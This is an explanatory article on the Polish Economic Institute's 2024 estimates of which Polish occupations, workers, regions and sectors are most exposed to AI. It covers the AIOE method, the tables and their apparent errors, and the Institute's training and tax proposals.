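# The Polish Economic Institute's estimates of AI exposure in the Polish labour market

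## How the Institute estimated exposure to AI

The Polish Economic Institute (Polski Instytut Ekonomiczny, PIE) is a public economic think tank in Warsaw whose history goes back to 1928. In October 2024 it published *AI na polskim rynku pracy*, by Korgul, Witczak and Święcicki, together with an English edition, *AI on the Polish labour market*. The study estimates which occupations, groups of workers, sectors and regions artificial intelligence (AI) is likely to affect most. Its best-known result is that 3.68 million people in Poland, about 22% of the workers it covers, have jobs in the 20 occupational groups most exposed to AI.

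Exposure is the degree to which AI can perform or assist with the abilities or tasks that an occupation requires. Korgul and colleagues warn in their key findings that their figures are not a count of jobs that AI will replace. They write that people in exposed occupations can expect AI tools to handle some of their tasks, and that these people may find their work easier and more productive or may lose their jobs.

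The Institute measured exposure with an American index, the AI Occupational Exposure index (AIOE), which Felten, Raj and Seamans introduced in *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence* (2021). It did not use an index from the International Labour Organization (ILO) or the OECD. Korgul and colleagues chose the AIOE partly because international institutions and governments already used it for national estimates, and partly because it has separate versions for language models and image generation. It also produces a ranking rather than a number of affected workers, which they think is more suitable while the technology is changing so fast.

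By design, the AIOE does not distinguish between AI that replaces workers and AI that assists them. Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023), in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?*, give the example of telemarketers, whose exposure score would be the same whether software followed the customer's answers and gave them suitable prompts in real time or a bot made the call alone. Researchers still use the index. Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025), in *AI and Jobs*, ranked US occupations by it, and *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026), a study of the returns to schooling and experience, uses it as the main measure. *Practice Makes Perfect* contrasts it with a measure based on whether a language model could substantially cut the time a task takes at equal quality, which involves a judgment about substitution that the AIOE avoids.

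### How the index works

The AIOE links 52 human abilities to ten applications of AI. The abilities, such as oral comprehension, inductive reasoning and arm-hand steadiness, come from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, which uses the same 52 to describe every occupation. Four of the AI applications deal with language (language modelling, translation, reading comprehension and speech recognition), three with images (recognising objects in them, answering questions about them and generating new ones), two with games (strategy games such as chess, and real-time video games) and one with recognising pieces of instrumental music. Felten and colleagues chose them from categories used by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights non-profit that tracked progress in AI, keeping those in which it had recorded activity and progress since 2010.

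To link the lists they surveyed gig workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. The answers gave each of the 520 pairs of an application and an ability a relatedness score between 0 and 1. Adding up the ten scores of an ability gives that ability's exposure:

$$A_j = \sum_{i=1}^{10} x_{ij}$$

Here $i$ stands for the application, $j$ for the ability, and $x_{ij}$ for the relatedness score of the pair. An ability that scored 0.5 with every application would have an exposure of 5. The exposure of an occupation $k$ is then a weighted average over its abilities:

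$$AIOE_k = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{52} w_{jk} A_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{52} w_{jk}}, \qquad w_{jk} = L_{jk} I_{jk}$$

The weight $w_{jk}$ is the product of two ratings. $L_{jk}$ is the level of ability $j$ that occupation $k$ requires (also called "prevalence" in the 2021 paper), and $I_{jk}$ is the importance of that ability in the occupation. O\*NET rates level on a scale up to 7 and importance on a scale up to 5, so Felten and colleagues divide each rating by its scale's maximum to make the two count equally. For chief executives, for example, oral comprehension has a level of 4.88 and an importance of 4.5, so its weight is about 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.63. Static strength has a level of 0, so it does not affect their score.

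As an invented example, suppose there are only two abilities, written comprehension with an exposure of 7 and manual dexterity with an exposure of 2. A clerk needs a lot of written comprehension (level 0.8 × importance 0.9 = weight 0.72) and little dexterity (level 0.3 × importance 0.4 = weight 0.12). The clerk's raw score is (7 × 0.72 + 2 × 0.12) / (0.72 + 0.12) = 6.29. A packer with the two weights swapped gets (7 × 0.12 + 2 × 0.72) / 0.84 = 2.71.

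Felten and colleagues finally rescale the raw scores so that the mean across 774 US occupations is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. If the raw mean were 4.8 and the standard deviation 1.2 (invented numbers again), the clerk would score 1.24 and the packer −1.74. The packer's negative score means that the job is less exposed than the average occupation, not that it has no exposure.

Without the denominator, occupations that draw on many abilities would score high simply because the sum has more terms. In the US data, surgeons had the third-highest total before division and physicists the fourth. After division, physicists were still 1.35 standard deviations above the mean, while surgeons, who need physical and sensory abilities as well as cognitive ones, fell to just below it.

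The index largely tracks how much of a job is mental work, because all ten applications relate most strongly to cognitive and sensory abilities. Sensory abilities can matter a good deal. Cognitive abilities make up 80% of the weighted total for both accountants and mathematical technicians, yet accountants are at the 99th percentile of exposure and the technicians are at the 68th. The accountants' remaining abilities are almost all sensory (seeing, hearing, speaking), whereas nearly half of the technicians' remaining abilities are physical or psychomotor.

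To adapt the index to language models, Felten and colleagues weight each relatedness score by $\alpha_i$, so that $A_j = \sum_i \alpha_i x_{ij}$. The original index sets all ten weights to 1. The language-model version, which the Institute labels AIOE LLM, keeps the weight of 1 for language modelling and sets the other nine to 0. *Occupational Heterogeneity in Exposure to Generative AI* (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2023) also covers image generation, which the Institute labels AIOE GenIm. The language-model scores correlate with the original ones at 0.979 across US occupations, so the two rankings differ little overall. Korgul and colleagues treat the original AIOE as their main measure and the other two as supplementary.

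### From American occupations to Polish workers

Polish statistics use a national classification of occupations and specialities, KZIS, so Korgul and colleagues had to convert the American scores. They merged 938 O\*NET occupations into 121 KZIS groups and left out 12 occupations that had no counterpart in KZIS. (The 2021 paper scores only 774 occupations. The larger number presumably counts O\*NET's finer codes, several of which can share a score.) They used a conversion table from the Institute for Structural Research (IBS), Hardy's *Przejściówki klasyfikacji zawodów* (2016), which maps O\*NET codes to ISCO, the international classification that most European data use. A companion table, Hardy's *Occupation classifications crosswalks* (2016), maps ISCO to KZIS.

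One Polish group often covers several American occupations, so the Institute averaged their scores, weighting them by US employment. For example, in the list that Felten and colleagues published, the American occupations that seem to belong in the Polish group of systems analysts and programmers have language-model scores from 0.789 for web developers to 1.166 for systems software developers. The Polish group's score of 0.98 depends on how many Americans do each of these jobs. The lowest score in the Polish top 20 for language models is 0.95, so weighting by a workforce with somewhat more web developers could take the whole group, with its 359,300 workers, out of the top 20.

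Some Polish scores are the American scores for the corresponding occupations. General secretaries in Poland score 1.25 on the language-model version, and the matching American secretaries score 1.254.

The Institute first used Polish data in the last step, when it took the number of workers in each of the 121 groups from the 2022 Labour Force Survey (BAEL), a household survey. To compare workers by sex, education and voivodeship (Poland's 16 regions), it averaged the group scores for each category of workers, weighting each group by how many of those workers were in it. For sectors of the economy, it instead converted an American industry index from the 2021 paper, so even the mix of occupations within each sector is American. Korgul and colleagues urge great caution with the sector results.

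### Where the 3.68 million comes from

The Institute ranked the groups by AIOE and counted the workers in the top 20 groups. The published headcounts for these groups add up to 3,683,100 people, or 22% of the roughly 16.5 million workers in the study, which matches the Institute's count. The Polish Economic Institute's press release, *Every fifth worker in Poland holds a job most exposed* (2024), rounds this share to one worker in five.

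The Institute often writes of "20 occupations", but these are occupational groups, and they vary widely in size. Mathematicians, actuaries and statisticians, ranked second, number 9,700, which is so few that Korgul and colleagues advise against using the figure because of sampling error. Office support staff, ranked 20th, number 488,300, and leaving them out lowers the total to 3.19 million. The table below gives the totals for other cutoffs, calculated from the Institute's headcounts, except for the last row, which is the Institute's own estimate.

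| Groups counted as "most exposed" | Workers | Share of 16.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 1.79 million | 11% |
| Top 15 | 2.66 million | 16% |
| Top 19 | 3.19 million | 19% |
| Top 20 | 3.68 million | 22% |
| All groups above the average score | 8.4 million | 51% |

There is no apparent break in the scores just above 20th place. The groups ranked 17th to 20th all score between 1.00 and 1.02 and together include 906,700 workers, a quarter of the headline figure. An error of a few hundredths of a point in these scores could move hundreds of thousands of workers in or out of that figure.

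The published scores may also contain larger errors. Teachers in lower and upper secondary schools (109,400 people, not counting vocational teachers) rank among the least exposed groups on the main index, at −1.17, but among the most exposed on the language-model version, at +1.25. The two indices have a correlation of 0.979 in the American data, so a misplaced minus sign seems the most likely explanation. If the teachers' true score is +1.17, they enter the top 20, office support staff drop to 21st place, and the headline figure becomes 3.30 million, or 20% of workers.

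State supervisory officials show the opposite pattern, scoring +1.32 on the main index and −1.06 on the language-model version. The language-model score looks like the wrong one, since American tax examiners, who do similar work, score 1.253 on it. Reversing its sign would not change the headline figure, but it would raise the Institute's count for the language-model top 20 from 3.45 million to 3.63 million. Korgul and colleagues also make a smaller error in counting the groups, putting 57 above the average and 69 below it, which adds up to 126 instead of 121.

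### How much the method can bear

The AIOE formula includes how related AI applications are to abilities, but not how well AI systems perform. The same 20 groups would therefore lead the ranking, with the same 3.68 million workers, whether AI stopped improving or became far more capable. Korgul and colleagues write that the method allows only comparisons between occupations, and that a higher score means only that AI will play a larger role in an occupation and bring bigger changes to it. They count it as an advantage that the method does not give a specific number of affected workers. That is a good defence of the ranking, but it is hard to reconcile with a headline that is a specific number of workers.

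The effect of relying on American data is harder to assess. Korgul and colleagues acknowledge that people in the same occupation may do different things in Poland and the United States, that the two countries differ in technical equipment and digitisation, and that American employment weights make the Polish results less precise. They advise caution about the results but do not estimate the size or direction of the error. The two ends of the ranking are probably reliable, since lawyers surely do more reading and reasoning than farm labourers in both countries. The middle of the ranking and the area around the cut-off are much less reliable, and checking them requires information on what Polish workers do, which some later indices use.

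The list of AI applications is old for the field. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's tracking project had slowed after 2017, and the 2021 paper appeared a year and a half before ChatGPT was released in November 2022. *Follow the money* (2024), which proposes a rival index based on AI startups, observes that the makers of such indices select applications "either arbitrarily or based on AI benchmarks". The AIOE gives playing video games the same weight as language modelling and leaves out programming. It defines reading comprehension as answering simple questions about a text, although Korgul and colleagues cite work on language models passing the American bar exam and taking the Polish final medical exam.

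Korgul and colleagues reply that the list is a simplification covering the most likely and most common uses, and they add the language-model and image-generation versions to bring it up to date. Felten and colleagues offer some support for the original choices. Their scores stayed largely the same when they used other sets of applications, and the links between applications and abilities remained when they kept only survey respondents with graduate degrees or with degrees in computer science or engineering. American employers also advertised for AI skills more often in occupations with high scores. These checks largely answer the complaint about video games.

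The language-model version of the index does not fully answer the criticism that the measure is old. It changes the weights in the formula but keeps the relatedness scores from the original survey, which defined "language modeling" as the ability to model, predict or mimic human language. Respondents answered before ChatGPT was released, so the close agreement between the two indices is not independent evidence of what today's language models can do in a Polish office.

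## Which occupations and workers are most exposed

The Institute's top 20 groups are nearly all professional, managerial or office jobs. Financial specialists come first with a score of 1.45, about one and a half standard deviations above the average American occupation. In the table, a dash means the group is outside both the top 20 and the bottom 20 of that version, so Korgul and colleagues give no score for it.

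| Rank | Occupational group | Workers (thousands) | AIOE | AIOE LLM | AIOE GenIm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Financial specialists | 293.7 | 1.45 | 1.24 | 1.38 |
| 2 | Mathematicians, actuaries and statisticians | 9.7 | 1.42 | 1.23 | 1.51 |
| 3 | Legal specialists | 137.2 | 1.34 | 1.46 | 1.02 |
| 4 | State supervisory officials | 206.1 | 1.32 | −1.06 | – |
| 5 | Administration and management specialists | 467.2 | 1.25 | 1.29 | 0.94 |
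| 6 | Systems analysts and programmers | 359.3 | 1.22 | 0.98 | 1.64 |
| 7 | General secretaries | 51.6 | 1.19 | 1.25 | – |
| 8 | Sales, marketing and development managers | 98.6 | 1.18 | 1.17 | 1.26 |
| 9 | Financial and statistical staff | 66.3 | 1.14 | 0.98 | – |
| 10 | Academics | 101.4 | 1.13 | 1.41 | – |
| 11 | Engineers (except electrical) | 256.9 | 1.11 | – | 1.64 |
| 12 | Writers, journalists and philologists | 66.5 | 1.11 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
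| 13 | Business service and management managers | 223.6 | 1.11 | 1.07 | 1.04 |
| 14 | IT and telecommunications managers | 26.1 | 1.06 | – | 1.28 |
| 15 | Sales, marketing and PR specialists | 294.7 | 1.04 | 1.28 | 1.15 |
| 16 | Specialists in social and religious fields | 117.5 | 1.04 | 1.26 | – |
| 17 | Intermediate financial staff | 337.6 | 1.02 | 1.03 | – |
| 18 | Database and network specialists | 55.5 | 1.02 | – | 1.47 |
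| 19 | Librarians, archivists and museum staff | 25.3 | 1.01 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 20 | Office support staff | 488.3 | 1.00 | – | – |

Office support staff, administration and management specialists, programmers and intermediate financial staff together account for 1.65 million of the 3.68 million exposed workers, or 45%. Lawyers, who rank third by exposure, account for only 4%. Korgul and colleagues say the exposed workers largely do non-routine mental work, and that this sets AI apart from earlier waves of automation. That description fits lawyers and engineers better than secretaries and office support staff, whose work is probably much more routine.

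The 20 least exposed groups include 1.66 million workers, about 10% of those in the study. Labourers in farming, forestry and fishing score lowest (−1.68), followed by labourers in transport and storage (−1.65), industry (−1.63), and mining and construction (−1.59). The largest group near the bottom is cleaners and helpers in homes, offices and hotels, with 311,900 workers and a score of −1.47. Most of the others are machine operators or skilled manual workers, such as welders and woodworkers.

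Each Polish score is an average over several American occupations, so some extreme scores do not appear in the ranking. Telemarketers have the highest language-model score in Felten and colleagues' published list, 1.926, but no Polish group scores above 1.46.

### Language models and image generation

The top 20 groups on the language-model version of the index include 3.45 million workers. Lawyers have the highest score, 1.46, followed by academics at 1.41. Fifteen of the 20 groups are also in the top 20 on the main index. The other five are sales agents and brokers (323,200 people), teaching professionals outside the main school categories (173,500), secondary teachers (109,400), specialised secretaries and administrative staff (98,700) and customer information staff (94,900). Most of these jobs consist of talking or writing to people. The groups that drop out include engineers, database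 specialists, IT managers and office support staff. American general office clerks score 0.911 on this version and the cut-off for the Polish top 20 is 0.95, so the 488,300 office support staff probably miss the list by a few hundredths of a point.

Programmers fall from sixth place to 18th on this version of the index, which is hard to believe as a measure of their exposure to language models. Korgul and colleagues themselves cite an experiment in which access to an AI coding tool cut the time programmers spent on tasks by up to 56%. The index doesn't capture this effect because it rates general abilities rather than tasks such as writing code.

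In the image-generation version, the top 20 groups include 3.43 million people. Architects, surveyors and designers have the highest score, 1.86, ahead of programmers and engineers (both 1.64). The largest group new to the list is technicians in the physical and engineering sciences, with 419,600 workers. Secretaries, academics, office support staff and most financial staff drop out. Waiters and bartenders tie with cleaners for the lowest score, −1.83.

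Ten occupational groups are in the top 20 on all three versions, including financial specialists, lawyers, programmers, and administration and management specialists. These groups include 1.98 million workers, a little over half of the headline figure of 3.68 million. The smaller figure is the better count of Polish workers the method marks as exposed regardless of the kind of AI.

### Sex, education and age

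Women are more exposed than men on all three versions. The top 20 groups include 28% of working women (2.16 million) and 17% of working men (1.53 million). Women hold about 59% of these jobs but make up about 46% of the workers in the study.

The method gives men and women in the same occupational group the same score, so it cannot support Korgul and colleagues' claim that women are more exposed in all groups of occupations. Women's higher overall exposure comes entirely from the occupations they work in. The Institute similarly explains that women take manual jobs less often and tend to be better educated. The gap is smaller for image generation, probably because the most exposed occupations in that version include fewer secretaries and office staff and more engineers, technicians and managers in mining, industry and construction, where men are more common. The Institute does not publish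 the number of women in each group, so readers cannot tell how much any one group contributes to the gap.

The differences by education are much larger.

| Highest education | In the 20 most exposed groups | In the 20 least exposed groups |
|---|---|---|
| University | 44% | 3% |
| Secondary | 10% | 11% |
| Vocational or lower | under 1% | 20% |

Graduates hold 82% of the jobs in the 20 most exposed occupational groups, and 44% of all graduates work in those groups. This pattern follows largely from how the index is built, because it gives high scores to jobs that rely on mental abilities, and graduates hold most of those jobs in Poland. The English edition describes the 44% as a share of people in professions that require a degree, but in the Polish original it is a share of people who have a degree, whatever their job.

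Exposure rises with education, with one exception. On the image-generation version, workers with vocational or lower education score higher on average than those with secondary education. This may be because image generation relates to visual and spatial abilities, which many skilled trades use, while service jobs such as waiting tables score very low.

Exposure also rises with pay, at least in the United States. Felten and colleagues matched 708 occupations to wage data, sorted them into 20 equal bins by language-model score, and found a strong positive correlation between exposure and wages. Korgul and colleagues expect that AI could raise the productivity and earnings of exposed graduates and so widen inequality in Poland. The worry is reasonable, but it assumes that AI will mostly help these workers, which the index doesn't measure.

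The study uses survey data to break down exposure by sex, education and region, but not by age. Its background chapters discuss age, mainly in survey results on who understands and uses AI, but also in a summary of research on robots and a box on the ageing workforce, which projects 2.1 million fewer workers by 2035. They do not show whether younger or older workers hold the more exposed jobs. A later index from the ILO and NASK, a Polish state research institute, does cover age.

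### Regions

Masovian voivodeship, which includes Warsaw, has the most exposed workforce by any of the Institute's measures. The 20 most exposed occupational groups employ 31% of its workers, and the 20 least exposed employ 6.4%. Lower Silesian (26%), Lesser Poland (25%) and Pomeranian (24%) voivodeships, whose main cities are Wrocław, Kraków and Gdańsk, have the next highest shares of workers in the 20 most exposed groups. Świętokrzyskie (14%) and Lublin (15%) have the lowest. Korgul and colleagues attribute the pattern to large cities, where specialised office jobs and technology firms concentrate. The method gives an occupation the same score in every region, just as it does for women and men, so regional differences can come only from the mix of occupations.

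The Institute also calculates an average score for each region, which ranges from −0.05 to 0.30 on the main index. Regions rank somewhat differently by this average than by share. The key findings list Masovian, Lesser Poland and Pomeranian as the most exposed voivodeships and omit Lower Silesian, which is second by share. The rankings can differ because the share counts only people above the cut-off, while the average includes everyone.

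A region can have a larger share of highly exposed workers than another region but a lower average score. Suppose that in one region 30% of workers score 1.2, 40% score 0 and 30% score −1.2, for an average of 0. In a second region 25% score 1.2, 70% score 0 and 5% score −1.2, for an average of 0.24. The Lower Silesian voivodeship may be a mild case of the first type, with many office jobs but also a good deal of manual work.

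Podlaskie, in the north-east, has one of the four lowest average exposure scores in the country, yet only 8% of its workers are in the bottom 20 groups, the second-lowest share after Masovian. Farming is a likely explanation. The bottom 20 includes farm labourers and the very few subsistence farmers, but not farmers who produce for the market. The American category of farmers and ranchers scores −0.158 on the language-model version, below average but far from the bottom. A region with many such farmers would have a low average without many workers in the lowest groups.

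Small regional differences deserve little weight. Korgul and colleagues advise against using survey estimates of fewer than 10,000 people, and 11 of the top 20 groups have fewer than 160,000 workers nationally, or under 10,000 per voivodeship on average. Adding the groups together reduces the sampling error, so the gap between 31% and 14% is surely real, though sampling error may still explain a gap as small as the one between 25% and 24%.

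### Sectors

Finance and insurance is the most exposed sector (2.05), followed by professional, scientific and technical activities (1.71), education (1.34), and information and communication (1.20). Agriculture, forestry and fishing is the least exposed (−2.00). Hotels and restaurants (−1.12), construction (−1.10) and transport (−1.02) are also well below average.

Sector scores do not always match the occupational ranking. Administration specialists are near the top of the occupational list, but the administrative and support services sector scores −0.61 because it includes cleaning and security firms. Retail and wholesale trade is slightly above average for exposure to language models (0.19) and well below average for image generation (−0.55).

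The sector scores contain no data on whether any firm uses AI, so they cannot support Korgul and colleagues' conclusion that finance, technology and communication lead in adopting it.

### Inconsistencies in the tables

Several figures in the study are inconsistent with one another. All of them appear in both the Polish original and the English edition, so none is a translation mistake.

The most important questionable score is the −1.17 for secondary teachers on the main index, and there is fairly strong evidence that the minus sign is a mistake. Their language-model score, 1.25, matches the 1.249 for American secondary teachers, which suggests that the Polish group's scores come from this one occupation. Singulariki's *Secondary School Teachers, Except Special and Career/Technical Education*, a web page that compiles public data on the American occupation, lists its main index score as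 1.2, higher than 82% of occupations. Education is also the third most exposed sector on the main index, which would be odd if secondary teachers were among the least exposed workers in Poland. Confirming the mistake would require the Institute's own calculations.

Putting teachers in the top 20 in place of office support staff would lower the headline figure but would not change who is more exposed. Even if all the office support staff were women and all the teachers were men, about 22% of working women would be in the top 20 groups, against 18% of men. Graduates' share of these jobs would rise above 82% unless more than about 86% of office support staff have degrees, which is unlikely. The average score of all Polish workers would rise by less than 0.02.

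The bottom of the ranking would change more. About 3% of graduates, or some 200,000 people, work in the 20 least exposed groups, and the 109,400 teachers probably make up about half of them.

The comparison with American tax examiners is not the only evidence of a sign error in the language-model score of state supervisory officials (−1.06). The group appears to cover officials who deal with taxes, customs, benefits and licences, as well as police investigators. In the American list, interviewers for government benefits score 1.417, compliance officers 0.572 and detectives 0.151. An average of such scores cannot be negative, because they are all positive. If the signs of both groups' scores were reversed, the main and language-model lists would share 16 groups instead of 15.

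The remaining inconsistencies are slips in counting or description:

- The groups above and below the average score add up to 126 instead of 121, but the numbers of workers in them (8.4 million and 8.1 million) do add up to the full 16.5 million, so the mistake is probably only in the count of groups.
- The text ranks the IT sector third for language models. The table puts it fourth, behind education. It is third for image generation, so the text may describe the wrong column.
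- The text counts six new groups in the image-generation top 20, but the table has seven. The text leaves out electrical engineers, who number 75,700.
- The text also omits lorry and bus drivers from the groups that are among the least exposed only on the language-model version. With 459,700 workers, they are the largest group on that list.

The broad order still holds, with professionals and office workers at the top and manual workers at the bottom. A Statistics Denmark analysis applied the same American language-model scores to Danish workers. Legal professionals also ranked first there, while painters and related building workers ranked last. The painters' group is sixth from the bottom in the Polish ranking. This comparison helps check the conversion from American to European occupations, but it can't test the scores themselves because both studies use the same ones.

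Indices of AI exposure only partly agree on which occupations are most exposed. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) finds that the index by Felten and colleagues and a later one by Eloundou and colleagues, which is based on language models, both show the highest exposure in higher-skilled occupations. Webb's index, built from patents, also gives high exposure to some lower-skilled work, including production jobs, which are near the bottom of the Polish ranking. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who scored how suitable work is for machine learning, found similarly high exposure in all broad occupational categories, with most of the variation within them.

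## What the Institute recommended and how the press read it

Korgul and colleagues want Polish firms to use more AI, partly because the country will soon have fewer workers. In 2023 a quarter of working people aged 18 to 64 were at least 50. The Institute projects that the workforce will shrink by 2.1 million people, or 12.6% of current employment, by 2035. Education could lose up to 29% of its workers, health care up to 23%, and industry up to 11% (400,000 people). Korgul and colleagues expect the resulting rise in labour costs to push firms towards automation. They think automation could fill the gaps without raising unemployment if Poland has the right labour market policy and incentives for lifelong learning.

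This argument works only if AI can do the jobs that will be short of workers. Korgul and colleagues cite a 2024 report by the Institute for Structural Research and the newspaper *Puls Biznesu*. That report also used the AIOE and found that exposure tends to be higher in occupations with larger projected shortages. The Polish Economic Institute's own sector scores are less encouraging, because health care (0.62) and education are above average for exposure but manufacturing (−0.40) is below it.

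Current shortages fit the argument even less well. In a November 2025 survey reported in the Polish Economic Institute's weekly bulletin, *Tygodnik Gospodarczy PIE* (2025), 60% of construction firms named a lack of workers as a large or very large barrier to business, compared with 55% in transport and logistics and 34% in trade. Trade has about average exposure to AI, while construction and transport are among the least exposed sectors. Robots may help more than language models in those two sectors, but Polish industry had only 59 robots per 10,000 workers when the Institute wrote its report, one of the lowest figures in Europe.

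### Why firms adopt AI slowly

The first barrier that Korgul and colleagues name is cheap labour. An AI tool is worth buying when the labour it saves costs more than the tool. For example, a hypothetical tool that costs €200 a month and saves ten hours of work a month would save €250 if labour costs €25 an hour, but only €150 if labour costs €15 an hour.

The other barriers concern trust and skills. Some managers distrust the suppliers of AI services. Advanced systems often process sensitive data on outside servers, which creates a risk of leaks and may break a firm's compliance rules. Managers also worry about false answers from language models, and many workers lack the digital skills to use the tools well. Korgul and colleagues see one benefit in slow adoption, because it gives the country time to prepare.

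In the November 2025 survey, 67% of firms named labour costs as a large or very large barrier to business. The share was highest among small firms (72%) and lowest among large ones (62%). This is consistent with the point about cheap labour, because Polish labour can be cheap by European standards and still be expensive for a Polish firm, especially when wages rise faster than productivity, as the Polish Economic Institute reports they do. The question was also about business in general, not AI. Labour costs had been the most common complaint since December 2023, ten months before the Institute's report came out, so any pressure they put on firms to automate already existed when Korgul and colleagues described adoption as low.

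Of the Polish firms that don't use AI, 77% do not plan to adopt it until they have to, according to the Polish Economic Institute's press release *Z AI korzysta mniej niż co szósta firma w Polsce* (2025). A fifth of non-users named high costs as the main obstacle, almost twice the share among firms that use AI. This fits the argument about cheap labour, because both concern whether a tool pays for itself. Non-users also mentioned unprepared staff and the need for training more often than users did.

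The report put the share of firms using AI at 3.7%, the third lowest in the EU, and the share has risen since. Digital Poland's *The State of Digital Decade 2026 report* (2026) gives 8.4%, against an EU average of 20%. SGH, the Warsaw School of Economics, cites a Eurostat figure of 8% for 2025, which leaves out firms with fewer than ten people. Other survey data, from the Institute and the development ministry, show 16% of micro firms, 15% of small firms and 11% of large firms using AI, but Statistics Poland reports 33% for large firms. Jakub Witczak, who co-wrote the report, says young employees often start using free AI tools on their own, so the official figures may be too low.

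Korgul and colleagues also expected foreign-owned firms to adopt AI faster and take market share from domestic ones. The Polish Economic Institute reports in its 2025 release that almost 90% of firms with no plans to adopt AI have only Polish capital. This is weak evidence without knowing the share of all firms that have only Polish capital, which is probably also high. AI users were nearly 2.5 times as likely as non-users to serve foreign customers, which is more telling.

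### Training accounts, training leave and digital skills

Most of the Institute's proposals concern training. At the time of the report 8.7% of Polish adults were taking part in education or training, the sixth-lowest share in the EU. Korgul and colleagues recommend learning from two foreign schemes:

- In France, workers build up money from their employers in individual training accounts and later spend it on courses they choose themselves.
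- In Sweden, workers can take leave from all or part of their job to train. The leave is unpaid, but they can receive a grant of up to 80% of their lost income and apply for a loan on favourable terms. A worker on 8,000 zloty a month who took half-time leave would lose 4,000 zloty and, at the full rate, get back 3,200.

The French scheme pays for courses, while the Swedish one pays for time to study, and lack of time is probably the bigger obstacle for someone with a family and a full-time job. Korgul and colleagues accept that either scheme would need good career advice and some foresight about which skills employers will want.

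The exposure results support these proposals only in part. They show whose work is likely to change, but not what those people should learn or whether they will need a new occupation. This uncertainty favours accounts, which let each worker respond to changes in their own job. Exposed workers may not be the people who most need public money for training, however. More than four-fifths of them are graduates, who can probably find and afford courses more easily than other workers. Within the top 20 groups, secretaries and office support staff look like better targets than lawyers or financial specialists.

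Accounts that employers pay into would also miss people who have not yet found a job, such as new graduates, because no employer would be paying in for them. Korgul and colleagues expect AI to reduce openings for new workers in business services, a sector that employs more than 450,000 people in Poland, mostly graduates. In the Institute's 2025 research on firms, companies likewise reported more demand for programmers and data analysts and were cutting back on junior posts.

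There is some evidence that training works. In *Broadening the Gains from Generative AI*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) staff discussion note, Brollo, Dabla-Norris and colleagues (2024) cite American programmes that trained workers for particular industries and raised their earnings by 14–38% in the following year. Those programmes are unlike both the French accounts and the Swedish leave. Brollo and colleagues also suggest broader unemployment insurance and possibly wage insurance, which temporarily tops up the pay of displaced workers who take lower-paid jobs. The Institute proposes neither, although both would help people for whom retraining fails.

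Korgul and colleagues also want Poland to teach more people digital skills. They report that 44.3% of Poles had at least basic digital skills, 11.2 percentage points below the EU average and far below Poland's target of 80% by 2030. The share has since grown to 50.4%, according to *Poland* (Kralj, 2026), a profile on an EU website about digital skills. Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026) puts the EU figure for 2025 at about 60%, so the gap has narrowed only slightly. If the Polish share keeps growing by 6.7% a year, as it has since 2023, it will reach about 70% in 2030.

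The exposure ranking gives little support to teaching basic digital skills, since few of the graduates and office workers in the top 20 groups are likely to lack them. The better argument for this proposal is that weak skills slow adoption across the economy. The government was already working on the problem when the report came out, having adopted its Digital Competence Development Programme in February 2023.

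Teaching people to use AI itself fits the exposure results better. Korgul and colleagues suggest lessons in generative AI at school and more courses for adults, because frequent use does not make people good at it. Estimates of how many Poles use AI differ widely. In a 2024 Institute survey, more than 65% of respondents said they had used a chatbot at least once, but only about 2% used one every day. Kralj reports that 22.7% of people in Poland used generative AI in 2025, against 32.7% in the EU. Use is unlikely to have fallen by two-thirds, so the surveys probably reached different people or used different questions.

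### Monitoring and the redesign of jobs

Korgul and colleagues ask the state to track AI adoption and its effects on firms, workers and the labour market. They also want ethical standards or codes of conduct for AI at work, and would involve the data protection, competition and telecommunications regulators, along with ministries, industry bodies and non-profits.

The exposure results support monitoring more than the other proposals, because only data on jobs and pay can show whether AI is replacing workers or helping them. Monitoring could start from the exposure ranking. If AI is replacing workers, employment or hiring should weaken in the top 20 groups compared with similar groups lower in the ranking, and a statistical office could check this every quarter.

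NASK's *Generatywna sztuczna inteligencja a polski rynek pracy* (2025) estimates exposure at one point in time. Gov.pl's *Raport Otwarcia*, the opening report of a research project on generative AI and the Polish labour market, describes plans for interviews, focus groups and a national survey of what people know, need and fear. The survey would be useful, but a single round cannot provide the continuous tracking of effects that the Institute proposes.

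Redesigning jobs is a task for employers. A firm would list the skills its processes use, work out which of them AI is replacing or soon will, and hire people whose skills complement the technology. It would also retrain its current staff early. This is sensible advice, but the Institute's index is too coarse to help firms follow it. They need information about tasks, because an occupation's score can't show a bank which parts of an analyst's day to hand over to software.

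### Higher corporate tax

The most far-reaching proposal is to raise corporate income tax, though Korgul and colleagues do not suggest a specific rate. They argue that the current balance between taxes on labour and taxes on companies could lead firms to replace too many workers with AI. A higher rate could counter the resulting inequality and pay for education. It could also make up for lost taxes on wages, since the companies that gain from automation would pay more.

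A standard worry in economics is that firms will replace too many workers. Taxes on wages make employees more expensive and light taxes on capital make software cheaper, so a firm may automate a job even when the software is barely better than the worker. The firm also ignores some consequences of dismissing the worker, such as unemployment benefits and the time the worker needs to find another job.

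The Institute cites Brollo and colleagues for this argument, and they largely agree with it. They write that taxing capital lightly compared with labour can contribute to excessive job displacement, and they favour stronger taxes on corporate profits and other capital income, partly to fund education and social spending. They advise against a special tax on AI because it would be hard to define and easy to avoid by moving the AI abroad. The Institute doesn't propose such a tax either. Their recommendations go beyond a higher corporate rate to include taxes on excess profits, better enforcement against evasion and higher taxes on capital gains.

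Their evidence applies less clearly to Poland. The long decline in capital taxes that concerns them took place in advanced economies. Emerging economies, among which the IMF usually counts Poland, generally tax capital income more heavily than labour income. Brollo and colleagues also estimate that cutting the corporate tax rate by one percentage point lowers labour's share of national income by about 0.1 points. If that held for Poland, raising the rate by five points would increase labour's share by only about half a point. The estimate is also uncertain. Brollo and colleagues call it significant in the main text for a panel of 42 advanced and emerging economies, but their annex shows that it is insignificant for the full panel and significant only at the 90% level for advanced economies alone.

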